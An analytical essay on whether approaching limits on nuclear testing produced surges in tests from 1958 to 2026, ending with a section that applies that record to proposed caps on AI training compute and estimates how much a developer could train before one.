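The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya. Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that it used eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons. Soviet testing had fallen from 23 tests in 1987 to 16 in 1988, seven in 1989 and one in 1990. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt on 5 October 1991, the country had already gone almost a year without a test.

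Public opposition explains part of the fall. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from a test in Kazakhstan, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a protest movement that soon had mass support. The Soviet government held only seven of the 18 tests it had planned for that year, and none in Kazakhstan after October. In August 1991 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site. A small nuclear device that crews had placed in a tunnel for a test remained there until engineers destroyed it with conventional explosives four years later.

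After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia still had the Novaya Zemlya test site, and in February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to remain ready for a few tests a year in case the halt in testing ended. Viktor Mikhailov, the minister for atomic energy and a former weapons scientist, argued for more tests. But crews could work in the Arctic for only part of the year, and the government was struggling to pay the people who would design and prepare the devices. Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's two weapons laboratories, killed himself in October 1996 after months of unpaid wages at the laboratory.

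Russia also had less reason to fear that its rivals would gain an advantage, because the United States and Britain had stopped testing. A Russian test would have given the American laboratories an argument for resuming. Lack of money was probably not the only reason Russia held back, since it could have afforded one or two tests if Yeltsin had thought them essential. But it made a series like the one in 1958 unrealistic, even with several years' notice.

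### Britain's dependence on Nevada

Britain carried out its last test, Bristol, in Nevada on 26 November 1991. Britain no longer had a site of its own. Christmas Island had become part of independent Kiribati in 1979, and its old desert sites were in Australia, which strongly opposed testing.

A 1992 American law would have let Britain hold up to three more tests, but only if the United States reopened its test site. John Major's government wanted to keep that option, but Clinton decided in July 1993 not to resume testing, which ended British tests too. The British halt is therefore weak evidence of how Britain would have behaved with a free choice.

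Britain, however, did not need the tests urgently. Its new warhead for Trident submarine missiles went to sea in December 1994, so designers had presumably finished the necessary explosions before the halt. The government also cancelled a planned air-launched nuclear missile in October 1993, and that missile's warhead might have needed further tests. Britain still benefited from American data and experiments under their 1958 agreement, an alternative France did not have.

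### India's attempt in 1995

India had more reason to hurry than any of the declared nuclear powers. It had tested only once, and a lasting ban would have left it with a single, fairly simple design. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to join, extended it indefinitely, and negotiators in Geneva were approaching a complete test ban. Indian scientists pressed the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, for permission to test before testing became much harder.

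American satellites detected unusual activity that autumn at Pokhran, the desert site of the 1974 explosion. On 15 December 1995 the New York Times reported that India might be preparing to test. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed satellite evidence to a senior Indian official, Clinton telephoned Rao, and no test took place.

How close Rao came to testing is uncertain. He may have backed down because of American pressure, or because sanctions would have hurt an economy still recovering from the 1991 crisis. An election was also due in 1996. Or he may have only wanted to prepare the option. But the preparations are good evidence that the approaching treaty mattered, because India made them while the text was still being negotiated and it could have tested before any country signed.

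Rao lost the election. In May 1996 Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became prime minister. He reportedly told the scientists to go ahead, then held them back because he might lose a confidence vote. His government fell after 13 days, and the coalition that replaced it chose not to test. India made both attempts before the treaty opened for signature, but neither produced an explosion.

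### The tests of May 1998

India refused to sign the treaty. It objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any set date, and that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification. India blocked agreement in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). If the treaty had not taken effect by September 1999, three years after it opened for signature, it provided for a conference. Many Indians expected the other governments to use that conference to pressure India.

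This is the basis for the argument that India tested because it was running out of time to do so. Jaswant Singh, a close adviser to Vajpayee who later became foreign minister, argued in 1998 that the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban meant India had to either test or give up its nuclear option. On this view, India had until about September 1999 to test, even though it had never accepted the ban.

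Vajpayee returned to power on 19 March 1998. On 11 May India exploded three devices simultaneously at Pokhran, and two days later it exploded two more. It described them as a hydrogen bomb of about 45 kilotons, a fission bomb of about 15, and three devices of less than a kiloton each. Seismologists outside India thought the first day's total yield was much lower, perhaps 10 to 20 kilotons, and many doubted that the hydrogen bomb had worked fully. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped organise the tests, said the hydrogen bomb had not worked fully.

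Some features of the series are consistent with India treating it as a last chance to test. India tried several designs in three days and collected data for computer simulation, which its government gave as one purpose of the tests. It then declared a moratorium and offered to accept some of the treaty's obligations, much as France had promised to sign after its final tests. That September, Vajpayee told the United Nations that India did not want to delay the treaty's entry into force beyond September 1999.

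The date of the tests fits a domestic explanation better. The BJP and its predecessor had wanted an Indian bomb since the 1960s, and the BJP's 1998 manifesto promised to consider deploying one. Vajpayee had apparently tried to test the last time he was in office, and he approved the tests within weeks of returning. A different result in either election could have changed the date of the tests or prevented them, even with the same treaty. The tests were also popular, which helped Vajpayee because his coalition was fragile.

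Regional threats were another motive. After the first tests, Vajpayee wrote to Clinton about a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, meaning China, and about its help for Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan had also tested a new missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April. But India's test shafts were largely ready before that launch, and China had been a nuclear power for more than 30 years. The threats are therefore a better explanation for India's desire for nuclear weapons than for its decision to test them that May.

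The treaty most likely meant that Indian leaders could no longer indefinitely put off deciding whether to test, while the BJP's victory determined when they decided. The evidence that the deadline pushed India to act is stronger for the 1995 preparations than for the 1998 tests.

### Pakistan's answer

Pakistan said it exploded five devices on 28 May 1998, 17 days after India's first tests that month, and one more on 30 May. That brought its total to six, the same as India's including the 1974 explosion. Its engineers had prepared a tunnel in the Chagai hills many years earlier, so they could test quickly once Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed. Clinton had telephoned Sharif several times and offered aid if Pakistan did not test.

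There is little evidence that the test ban influenced Pakistan's timing. Pakistan had refused to sign the treaty unless India did, and it had not tested in 1995 or 1996. Sharif faced overwhelming pressure at home to respond to India, much as Kennedy felt he had to respond to the Soviet Union in September 1961.

The Indian tests also ended the American legal ban, which was to last only until another country tested after September 1996. Since then, the United States has refrained from testing as a matter of policy and under its obligations as a signatory. The US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in October 1999. Opponents argued that low-yield cheating would be hard to detect and that Stockpile Stewardship might not work. Since May 1998, only North Korea has openly tested, six times between 2006 and 2017.

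### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's announcement

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. It said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified, and it promised not to test unless the United States did. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation's preparatory commission, told Kommersant that Russia still operates all 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends the data to Vienna.

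On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test warheads. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Trump could have meant nuclear explosions or missile flight tests, and later statements by his vice president and defence secretary did not settle which. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny.

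In 2017 the Energy Department estimated that it could carry out a simple explosive test within six to ten months of an order, but that a test with full instruments would take two to three years. A quick test would therefore have been mainly a political signal. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Countries with few past tests have more to learn from new ones than the United States does.

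### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told a meeting in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 ban. DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

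The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said that both were far weaker than a 500-ton explosion, the smallest the network can reliably detect anywhere in the world, and that their cause could not be determined from the data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a weak signal from the region of Lop Nor. An explosion could have produced it, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

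DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. The most effective known case was in a salt dome, where the explosion looked 70 times smaller than it was. Liang cites a 2012 study in which the American National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nor. A 300-ton explosion there would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The Academies also warned that testers could not be sure in advance how well a cavity would work.

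The National Academies thought that even tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield bombs, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve some designs. If the accusation is true, China would have gained some of the data it gave up in 1996, but it could not have tested a modern hydrogen bomb at full power. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 1 October 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosive that was meant to make such hidden tests easier to recognise.

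Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground at Lop Nor, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. According to Kommersant, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia in November 2026.

### The position in late 2026

The halt still holds in the sense that no government is openly testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October that nobody outside the US government had confirmed its claims of very low-yield tests by China and Russia. A month earlier, he said the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

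Russia still threatens to respond in kind. Mikhail Ulyanov, its representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would take proportionate measures if any country tested, Digi24 reports. Floyd fears that one test would lead other countries to resume testing or to test for the first time. Such a series of tests would resemble 1961 more than 1958 or 1995, since no new ban is approaching and the countries would be reacting to each other.

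There have been a few attempts to reduce the suspicion. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, from October 2026, describes informal talks in which China first raised the idea that it and the United States visit each other's nuclear facilities. The United States was also open to discussing test sites. Such visits could give each side some of the reassurance that the treaty's inspections would provide, but the talks were preliminary.

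On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. In their joint statement, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not mention testing. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, found no concrete agreement on arms control beyond that promise.

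## How large the surges were and what set them off

The clearest surge was in the United States, which held 77 tests in 1958, 3.4 times its average for the previous three years. The ratio falls to between 1.4 and 2.1 after allowing for the growth of the programme or for tests that were planned before Eisenhower announced the halt. The Soviet Union's uncorrected ratio for 1958 is almost as high as the uncorrected American one, but most of the other cases show little or no rise.

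### The cases side by side

The table compares testing before each limit with testing in an earlier period. Most counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Countries often tested in short seasons, so most rows use yearly rates instead of counting only the tests within the notice period. A ratio of 1 means a country tested at its earlier rate.

| Country and limit | Notice | Tests before the limit | Earlier tests | Ratio | Legal force and checks | What followed |
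|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1958 halt | 10 weeks | 77 in 1958 | 22.7 a year, 1955–57 | 3.4 | Promise; remote monitoring | 34-month halt, then Soviet breakout |
| Soviet Union, 1958 halt | 10 weeks | 34 in 1958 | 10.3 a year, 1955–57 | 3.3 | Promise; remote monitoring | Same |
| Britain, 1958 halt | 10 weeks | 5 in 1958 | 4.3 a year, 1955–57 | 1.2 | Promise; remote monitoring | No tests until 1962 |
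| Soviet Union, UN date of 1 January 1963 | 8 weeks | 79 in 1962 | 59 in 1961 | 1.3 | Non-binding request; remote monitoring | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| Both superpowers, 1963 treaty | 66 days | No atmospheric tests | At least 35, August–December 1962 | 0 | Binding treaty; remote monitoring | Testing moved underground |
| United States, 150-kiloton limit | 21 months | 22 in 1975 | 25 a year, 1971–73 | 0.9 | Promise until 1990; remote monitoring | Quarrel over compliance |
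| Soviet Union, 150-kiloton limit | 21 months | 19 in 1975 | 21.3 a year, 1971–73 | 0.9 | Promise until 1990; remote monitoring | Same |
| France, 1996 ban | 16 months | 6 in 1995–96 | 7 a year, 1989–91 | 0.9 | Treaty not in force; global monitoring | Ratified in 1998 |
| China, 1996 ban | Almost 3 years | 1.8 a year, 1992–96 | 0.8 a year, 1981–91 | 2.2 | Treaty not in force; global monitoring | Signed, not ratified |
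| United States, 1996 ban | 4 years | 0 | 7 a year, 1990–92 | 0 | American law, then treaty not in force | Signed, not ratified |
| Russia and Britain, 1996 ban | Almost 3 years | 0 | 8 a year (1988–90) and 1 a year (1989–91) | 0 | Treaty not in force; global monitoring | Both ratified; Russia revoked in 2023 |

Some of these ratios depend heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. China's ratio is 3.2 against 1985–91, when China held only four tests, but 1.1 against 1964–80. The Soviet ratio for 1962 would be 4.0 against the average for 1959–61, but two of those years had no tests because of the moratorium. France's ratio leaves out 1992–94, when France had suspended testing.

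The totals for 1975 also don't show what happened to large tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list refers to "a series of high-yield tests" in March 1976, the last month before the 150-kiloton limit, and the government introduced two new yield categories that month, 200 to 500 kilotons and 500 to 1,000. The United States therefore carried out at least part of the rush it had planned in 1974, although its total number of tests had fallen slightly.

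The ratios were highest where notice was shortest and the legal commitment was weakest. This does not show that long notice or a binding treaty prevents a surge, because the short notice periods all date from the most intense years of the arms race, and the only treaty that was binding from the start took effect after both superpowers had stopped the tests it banned.

### Correcting the American ratio

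Before any correction for the trend, the 77 tests in 1958 were 3.4 times the average for the previous three years, when the yearly totals were 18, 18 and 32. That average is too low a baseline because testing was already increasing. A straight line fitted to the three totals rises by seven tests a year and reaches 37 in 1958. If testing had instead grown by the same proportion as in 1957, the 1958 total would have been 57. Three years of data are too few to show which projection is better.

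The Atomic Energy Commission's plans provide another baseline. In January 1958, the Commission was planning up to 39 tests, according to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, a history of the Nevada Test Site. It planned 25 tests in the Pacific, three or four small underground tests in Nevada and up to ten safety tests. Eisenhower had approved only 27 of them by the end of that month, but the full list better reflects what the Commission wanted before it had a date for the halt.

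| Baseline for 1958 | Tests expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1955–57 | 23 | 3.4 |
| Straight-line trend | 37 | 2.1 |
| Commission's plan in January | 39 | 2.0 |
| Tests approved by 22 August | 54 | 1.4 |
| Same proportional growth as in 1957 | 57 | 1.4 |

The January plan would be too high a baseline if planners had already added tests because they feared a ban. Los Alamos National Laboratory writes that the Commission and its laboratories did seek an unprecedented number of tests as a moratorium became more likely in late 1957. But the Department of Energy reports that the Pacific plan had included more tests in spring 1957, 31 in all, before the Commission and Eisenhower cut it back. The prospect of a halt made the testers want more tests and the President want fewer, so the January plan may be too high or too low a baseline.

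The August baseline gives a cautious estimate because it treats every test approved before the announcement as ordinary. According to the Department of Energy's history, the June additions were partly due to the deadline, as the laboratories and the armed forces rushed to add tests to what might be their last series. The history also counts only seven extra Pacific tests in the June approval, but the series eventually grew by ten. Leaving the other three out of the August baseline would raise the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5.

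The Nevada programme grew through repeated additions. On 6 November 1957, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the General Manager by the Director of Military Application*, the commissioners' plan included only two or three small underground tests there for the following autumn. By January the autumn plan had ten or 11 tests, counting safety tests, and by June it had 14. In late August McCone requested up to 16. He then went back to Eisenhower five more times, and the testers ended up firing 37. The President approved the final changes on 29 October, two days before the halt.

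The United States held 54 more tests in 1958 than in an average year from 1955 to 1957. The January plan accounts for 16 of these, approvals between then and the announcement for 15, and approvals after the announcement for 23. The last group alone equaled an average year's testing in the earlier period. Between 23 and 38 of the year's tests could therefore have been responses to the expected halt. The upper figure is two more than the 36 counted from Eisenhower's approvals because the Nevada plan also grew between January and June.

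A narrower window would make the rush look much larger. Between 22 August and 31 October, the United States held 40 tests in 1958, 14 in 1957 and none in 1955 or 1956. The 1958 total for those weeks is 2.9 times the 1957 total but 8.6 times the average for 1955 to 1957. Much of the difference arises because the 1955 and 1956 testing seasons fell in other months.

### Four causes behind the same counts

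A high count before a deadline can have four causes, and each would leave different evidence.

- **Tests brought forward.** The government holds a test earlier than it had planned. The device should appear in a later year's programme, and testing should drop afterwards.
- **Extra tests.** The government would never have held the test without the deadline. The best evidence would be an approval that mentions the deadline, for a device that appears in no other plan.
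- **Answers to a rival.** The government decides to test because another country has. The decision should come after the rival's test and leave enough time to prepare.
- **Ordinary growth.** The programme was expanding anyway. Orders for weapons, budgets or drilling work should show this before anyone expected a ban.

The drop in testing after a complete halt doesn't show whether the earlier tests were extra or brought forward, because testing falls to zero either way. The United States held 77 tests in 1958 and none in the next two years. That averages 25.7 a year for 1958–60, only slightly more than in 1955–57. At the rate in the January plan, it would have held 78 tests in 1959 and 1960. The 38 tests it held beyond that plan in 1958 made up for about half of them.

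The American schedule suggests that the United States brought many of its late tests forward. From 1953 to 1957 it tested mainly in Nevada in odd years and mainly in the Pacific in even years, but in 1958 it held large series in both places. Hardtack II, the Nevada series that autumn, had 37 tests, compared with 30 in the main Nevada series of 1957. It may have been largely Trumpet, the operation planned for spring 1959, held about six months early. Comparing Trumpet's draft list of devices with those fired in Hardtack II would test this.

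Some of the repeated tests may have been needed only because the laboratories were in a hurry. The Nuclear Weapon Archive website says that the laboratories rushed as many types of device as possible to the test site, but also that no more than seven designs account for at least 29 of the 37 tests. With more time, designers could have studied each failure before firing the next version and might have needed fewer attempts.

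Ordinary growth also mattered in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States was speeding up its Polaris missile. The Commission added several tests to the Pacific plan that winter, mainly for the Polaris warhead. Safety experiments rose from three, one and eight in 1955–57 to 21 in 1958, partly because the new sealed weapons needed them. Leaving out all safety experiments lowers the uncorrected ratio only from 3.4 to 3.0. Hardtack II began 18 days before the Soviet tests of autumn 1958, so they cannot explain its start.

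The order approving the Soviet tests of autumn 1958 would be the most useful document for working out what set them off. An order dated before Hardtack I began on 28 April would rule out a reply to that series. An order dated after that but before Eisenhower's announcement on 22 August would rule out a reaction to the announcement, though the planners might still have expected a halt. Without the order, ordinary growth in testing remains a strong explanation.

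More of the 1962 tests were replies to a rival's tests. The Department of Energy's history describes the 1962 Soviet series as a response to Dominic, the American series in the Pacific. Nuclear Weapon Archive links the record American total both to the Soviet return to testing in 1961 and to the prospect of a permanent ban on atmospheric tests. A Soviet schedule from before Dominic began in April would show how many Soviet tests had another cause, and a revised schedule from November or December would show what the UN's deadline for ending tests added.

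In the later cases, most of the missing evidence is about individual weapons. The original test dates of the three unfinished American warheads would show whether the government brought their large tests forward in 1974–76. Some of France's last tests were delayed experiments that designers had planned for 1992. A list of that year's cancelled tests would distinguish this backlog from the tests that France added because of the ban.

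The Wisconsin Project says China wanted to perfect smaller warheads before the ban. That would have given China a motive to finish by 1996, but it does not show that China held more tests than it had planned. The drilling that Stillman saw at Lop Nor in 1990 supports the view that testing was growing for ordinary reasons. Records of when China ordered each shaft would be better evidence.

### Conditions for a surge

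A country can test faster only if it has spare capacity. China had to drill deep shafts through granite, which was slow, Britain relied on the American site, and Russia could hardly pay its scientists. The United States had two large test areas in 1958, but the autumn series still strained its testing system, which one participant recalled "was tired, tired, tired" by the end of the year. According to the Department of Energy's history, places to put devices became hard to find, so crews fired some safety experiments in "Gravel Gerties", small surface buildings under mounds of earth.

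Test capacity is of little use without designs ready to test. In August 1957 Strauss told Eisenhower that he had halved the number of Pacific tests that the laboratories and armed forces wanted. His reduced list had about 25 tests, so they had asked for roughly 50. American planners in 1974 likewise had three unfinished warheads, but in 1993 the United States had no nearly finished weapon waiting to be tested.

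A surge may also require the tester to expect the ban to last, but that expectation is clearly not enough. France and China had it in the 1990s, when the ban was meant to be permanent, yet neither tested unusually fast by its own longer-term standards. In 1958, people were less sure that the ban would last. Some American weapons scientists were optimistic that the moratorium would be short, partly because the military and the Commission supported keeping the Nevada site ready. However, Meade writes that no tests were planned beyond 31 October.

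A country is under more pressure to keep testing when a rival is still testing, because it could fall behind if it stops early. The superpowers were in this position in 1958, 1962 and 1974–76. After 1992 neither superpower was testing, and Clinton did not treat French and Chinese tests as a reason to resume.

It also matters whether anything can replace the banned tests. In 1958 the Commission's General Advisory Committee concluded that the United States could move nearly all its tests underground, except those for digging with nuclear explosions and for destroying missiles. Underground tests stayed legal in 1963, so the country had little need to rush its atmospheric tests. Britain could partly replace testing with the American designs it had access to after July 1958. Nothing could fully replace the high-yield tests that faced a deadline of March 1976. Smaller tests had no deadline, and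 only the large ones showed signs of a rush.

Even when all these conditions are met, political leaders must agree to the tests. Rao kept India from testing in 1995, and Clinton did not conduct the tests the United States was permitted. The approaching halt seems to have made approval easier in 1958, since Eisenhower went from demanding fewer tests to accepting repeated additions.

The conditions tended to appear and disappear together, so it is hard to judge how much each one mattered. The end of the Cold War removed the main rival, much of the demand for new warheads and, in Russia, most of the money.

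### Deadlines without a surge

People remember 1958 and 1962 because so many tests took place, so a list of famous episodes will exaggerate how often deadlines cause surges. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and again in November 1989, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's yearly totals show no rise before either halt. It conducted ten tests in roughly the first seven months of 1985, a slower pace than the 27 of 1984, and its testing was already falling in 1989. The United States conducted six tests in 1992, the year its last moratorium began, down from seven the year before.

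These halts are imperfect counterexamples. The Soviet government stopped testing unilaterally in 1985, so it could choose a date that suited its plans, and a sudden decision gives testers no time to rush. Protests had already disrupted Soviet testing by late 1989. A fair sample would include every limit that testers expected, and only those, whether testing rose, fell or stayed the same beforehand.

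An analysis of test surges should also include bans that people expected but that never came. In June 1957, when a moratorium seemed more likely, the Commission tried to move the Hardtack test series earlier and shorten it. The London disarmament talks broke down that September with no date set for another meeting. If countries had held extra tests that summer because they expected the talks to succeed, those tests would now look like ordinary growth, since no ban followed. They would also have raised the 1957 total, making the 1958 surge look smaller.

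The cases also influenced one another. The American and Soviet tests of 1958 were part of the same race to test before a halt, and the tests of 1961–62 followed from that halt's collapse. The French weapons division studied the American experience before its own final series. In the 1990s, France, China, the United States, Russia and Britain were all responding to the same treaty, and Britain could not test without American permission. The table's 11 rows therefore amount to perhaps three or four reasonably separate cases, too few to estimate the probability of a surge. The list of conditions also comes from the same cases it is supposed to explain.

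## What the tests suggest about a cap on AI training compute

No government had announced a binding cap on AI training compute by early December 2026, so the testing record offers only indirect evidence of how developers would behave before one. Developers probably have few idle chips, so they could not greatly increase their total computing before a cap, but they could put far more of it into one last large model. A rush would then look more like the one before the 1976 yield limit, when the United States sped up its large tests without testing more often overall, than the one in autumn 1958, when tests became more frequent.

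### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

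The limit is far below the compute used to train the largest existing models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for gpt-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's smaller models. MIRI's *Summary* says that about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025.

The draft would let developers keep using those models, which is a form of grandfathering. But it restricts how far they could improve them, because any further training of a model made before the treaty would count as post-training, which is limited to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A developer whose run was unfinished on the starting date would apparently have to stop or continue within that small allowance. It would still have a partly trained model that worked to some extent, whereas the crew that lowered Adams from its balloon in 1958 without firing it got no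 test results.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 yield limit as a precedent for putting a number in a treaty, and say it hindered the development of larger warheads at least somewhat. The treaty also shows a risk of advance notice, because American officials won extra money to finish large tests before it took effect. In an explanation of its thresholds, MIRI roughly imagines the AI agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, which is similar to the 21 months of notice before the 1974 limit took effect. Developers might have even longer, because MIRI expects the two governments to begin with smaller steps, such as telling each other about major training runs, and to negotiate limits later.

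A limit could also apply to hardware, for example by halting production of chips that can train large models. The rush would then be to buy chips, since those already sold would keep working. Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version, in which governments would also decommission existing chips and the factories that supply them. They thought a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They chose instead to keep the chips under monitoring so that people could keep using current AI.

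### Limits on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, has proposed limits on what companies do with their computing power. In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for American regulation:

- a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable;
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers, perhaps 70 per cent, and for openly published safety research, perhaps 25 per cent;
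- a rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

They think the government could impose some form of slowdown with little time to set it up, so developers might get only weeks of notice. On 18 November the group's next proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), estimated the effect of a cap starting in January 2027, about six weeks later. The cap would limit research that makes models more capable to 15 per cent of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean think the "intelligence explosion", a feared feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, would then be delayed by a year.

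A company under such a share cap could still train a large model, only more slowly. Finishing one just before the cap took effect would give it a head start over its rivals, whereas under MIRI's draft it would own a model that nobody else could legally train. The motive to rush should therefore be weaker under a share cap. The nine-month rule could create a different incentive, because a company that finished a model early could start using it for research sooner.

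### The statements of 30 November 2026

Two American developers published their own proposals within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it. He proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

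According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but preferred to let a regulator block models that reach certain abilities without adequate safeguards. His rule would cover the use of a model as well as its training, so finishing training before the rule began would not by itself exempt a dangerous model. Developers would still have some reason to hurry if they expected regulators to be more lenient with models already on sale.

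*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people, but gives no number or date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal also names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI would let the limits rise as safety methods improve. A developer that expects a limit to rise has less to gain from rushing to train a model before the limit takes effect, because it could train a similar one legally a few years later.

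Some laws already use FLOP thresholds, as a commenter on MIRI's explanation notes. The European Union's is 10<sup>25</sup> and California's is 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds impose extra duties but don't ban larger models, so they give developers much less reason to hurry than a cap would.

### What one cluster could train before a cap

Take again a developer whose 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. This is 40 per cent of 10<sup>15</sup>, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit. In one day, which has 86,400 seconds, the cluster would perform

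100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

It would pass MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours. With notice of a cap, the developer could go far beyond that limit by using the whole cluster for a single run.

How much this would be worth depends on how quickly others could catch up by using better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer restricted to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need log₃(*C*/10<sup>24</sup>) years of progress to match a model trained with *C* FLOP. The last column of the table shows the same comparison with an existing model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

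| Notice | Largest run (FLOP) | Progress needed to match it under a 10<sup>24</sup> cap | Progress gained over an existing 10<sup>26</sup> model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.5 years | None |
| 70 days, as in 1958 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 6 months | 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 21 months, as in 1974–76 | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7.0 years | 2.8 years |

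A company without a large model would gain a great deal from even two weeks of training. A company that already had a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would gain nothing in two weeks, but in 21 months it would gain almost three years' worth of progress. Long notice of a cap would therefore matter most to the leading developers, which also have the most chips.

These runs would be large compared with published figures, although many developers do not release theirs, and Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some models. About 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. A 70-day run would use 24 times that amount, which is more than twice California's threshold. The 21-month run would use 22 times California's threshold.

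Few developers would train one model for 21 months, because their methods would be old by the time the run finished. If methods improve threefold each year and a developer cannot change them during a run, the value of a run lasting *L* years is proportional to *L* × 3<sup>−*L*</sup> for a fixed finishing date. This is highest when *L* = 1/ln 3, or about 11 months. A developer with 21 months' notice would do best to spend the first ten months improving its methods and then train for 11, using about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. It could also buy more chips during those ten months, so the total might be higher.

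The estimates are rough. MIRI thinks methods may be improving faster than threefold a year, which would shorten the advantage of a last run before the cap. But its draft treaty would ban much of the research that improves them. If that ban worked, rivals training within the cap might not catch up with the last large models for as long as the treaty lasted. A stricter treaty would therefore increase what a developer gains by finishing a large run just before it takes effect.

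### What a finished model is worth

A nuclear test mainly gives designers knowledge, and they must still build the weapon, whereas a training run yields the product itself. The developer can copy the trained model at once and sell access to it, given enough chips to run it.

A model can also help to build its successor. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that companies have for years used their models to write data-filtering code and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. If a cap limited only compute, a developer could use its last large model to find methods that need less compute. By contrast, nuclear test data helped designers judge warheads after 1996 but did not help them get around the ban on explosions.

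This makes a rush before a compute cap potentially more dangerous than a rush of tests. The late American tests of 1958 were small, and one more of them would not have defeated the purpose of the halt. But MIRI's cap is meant to keep anyone from training a system that could cause a catastrophe, and a single model trained in the rush could be such a system. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before such a system exists, because afterward they would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

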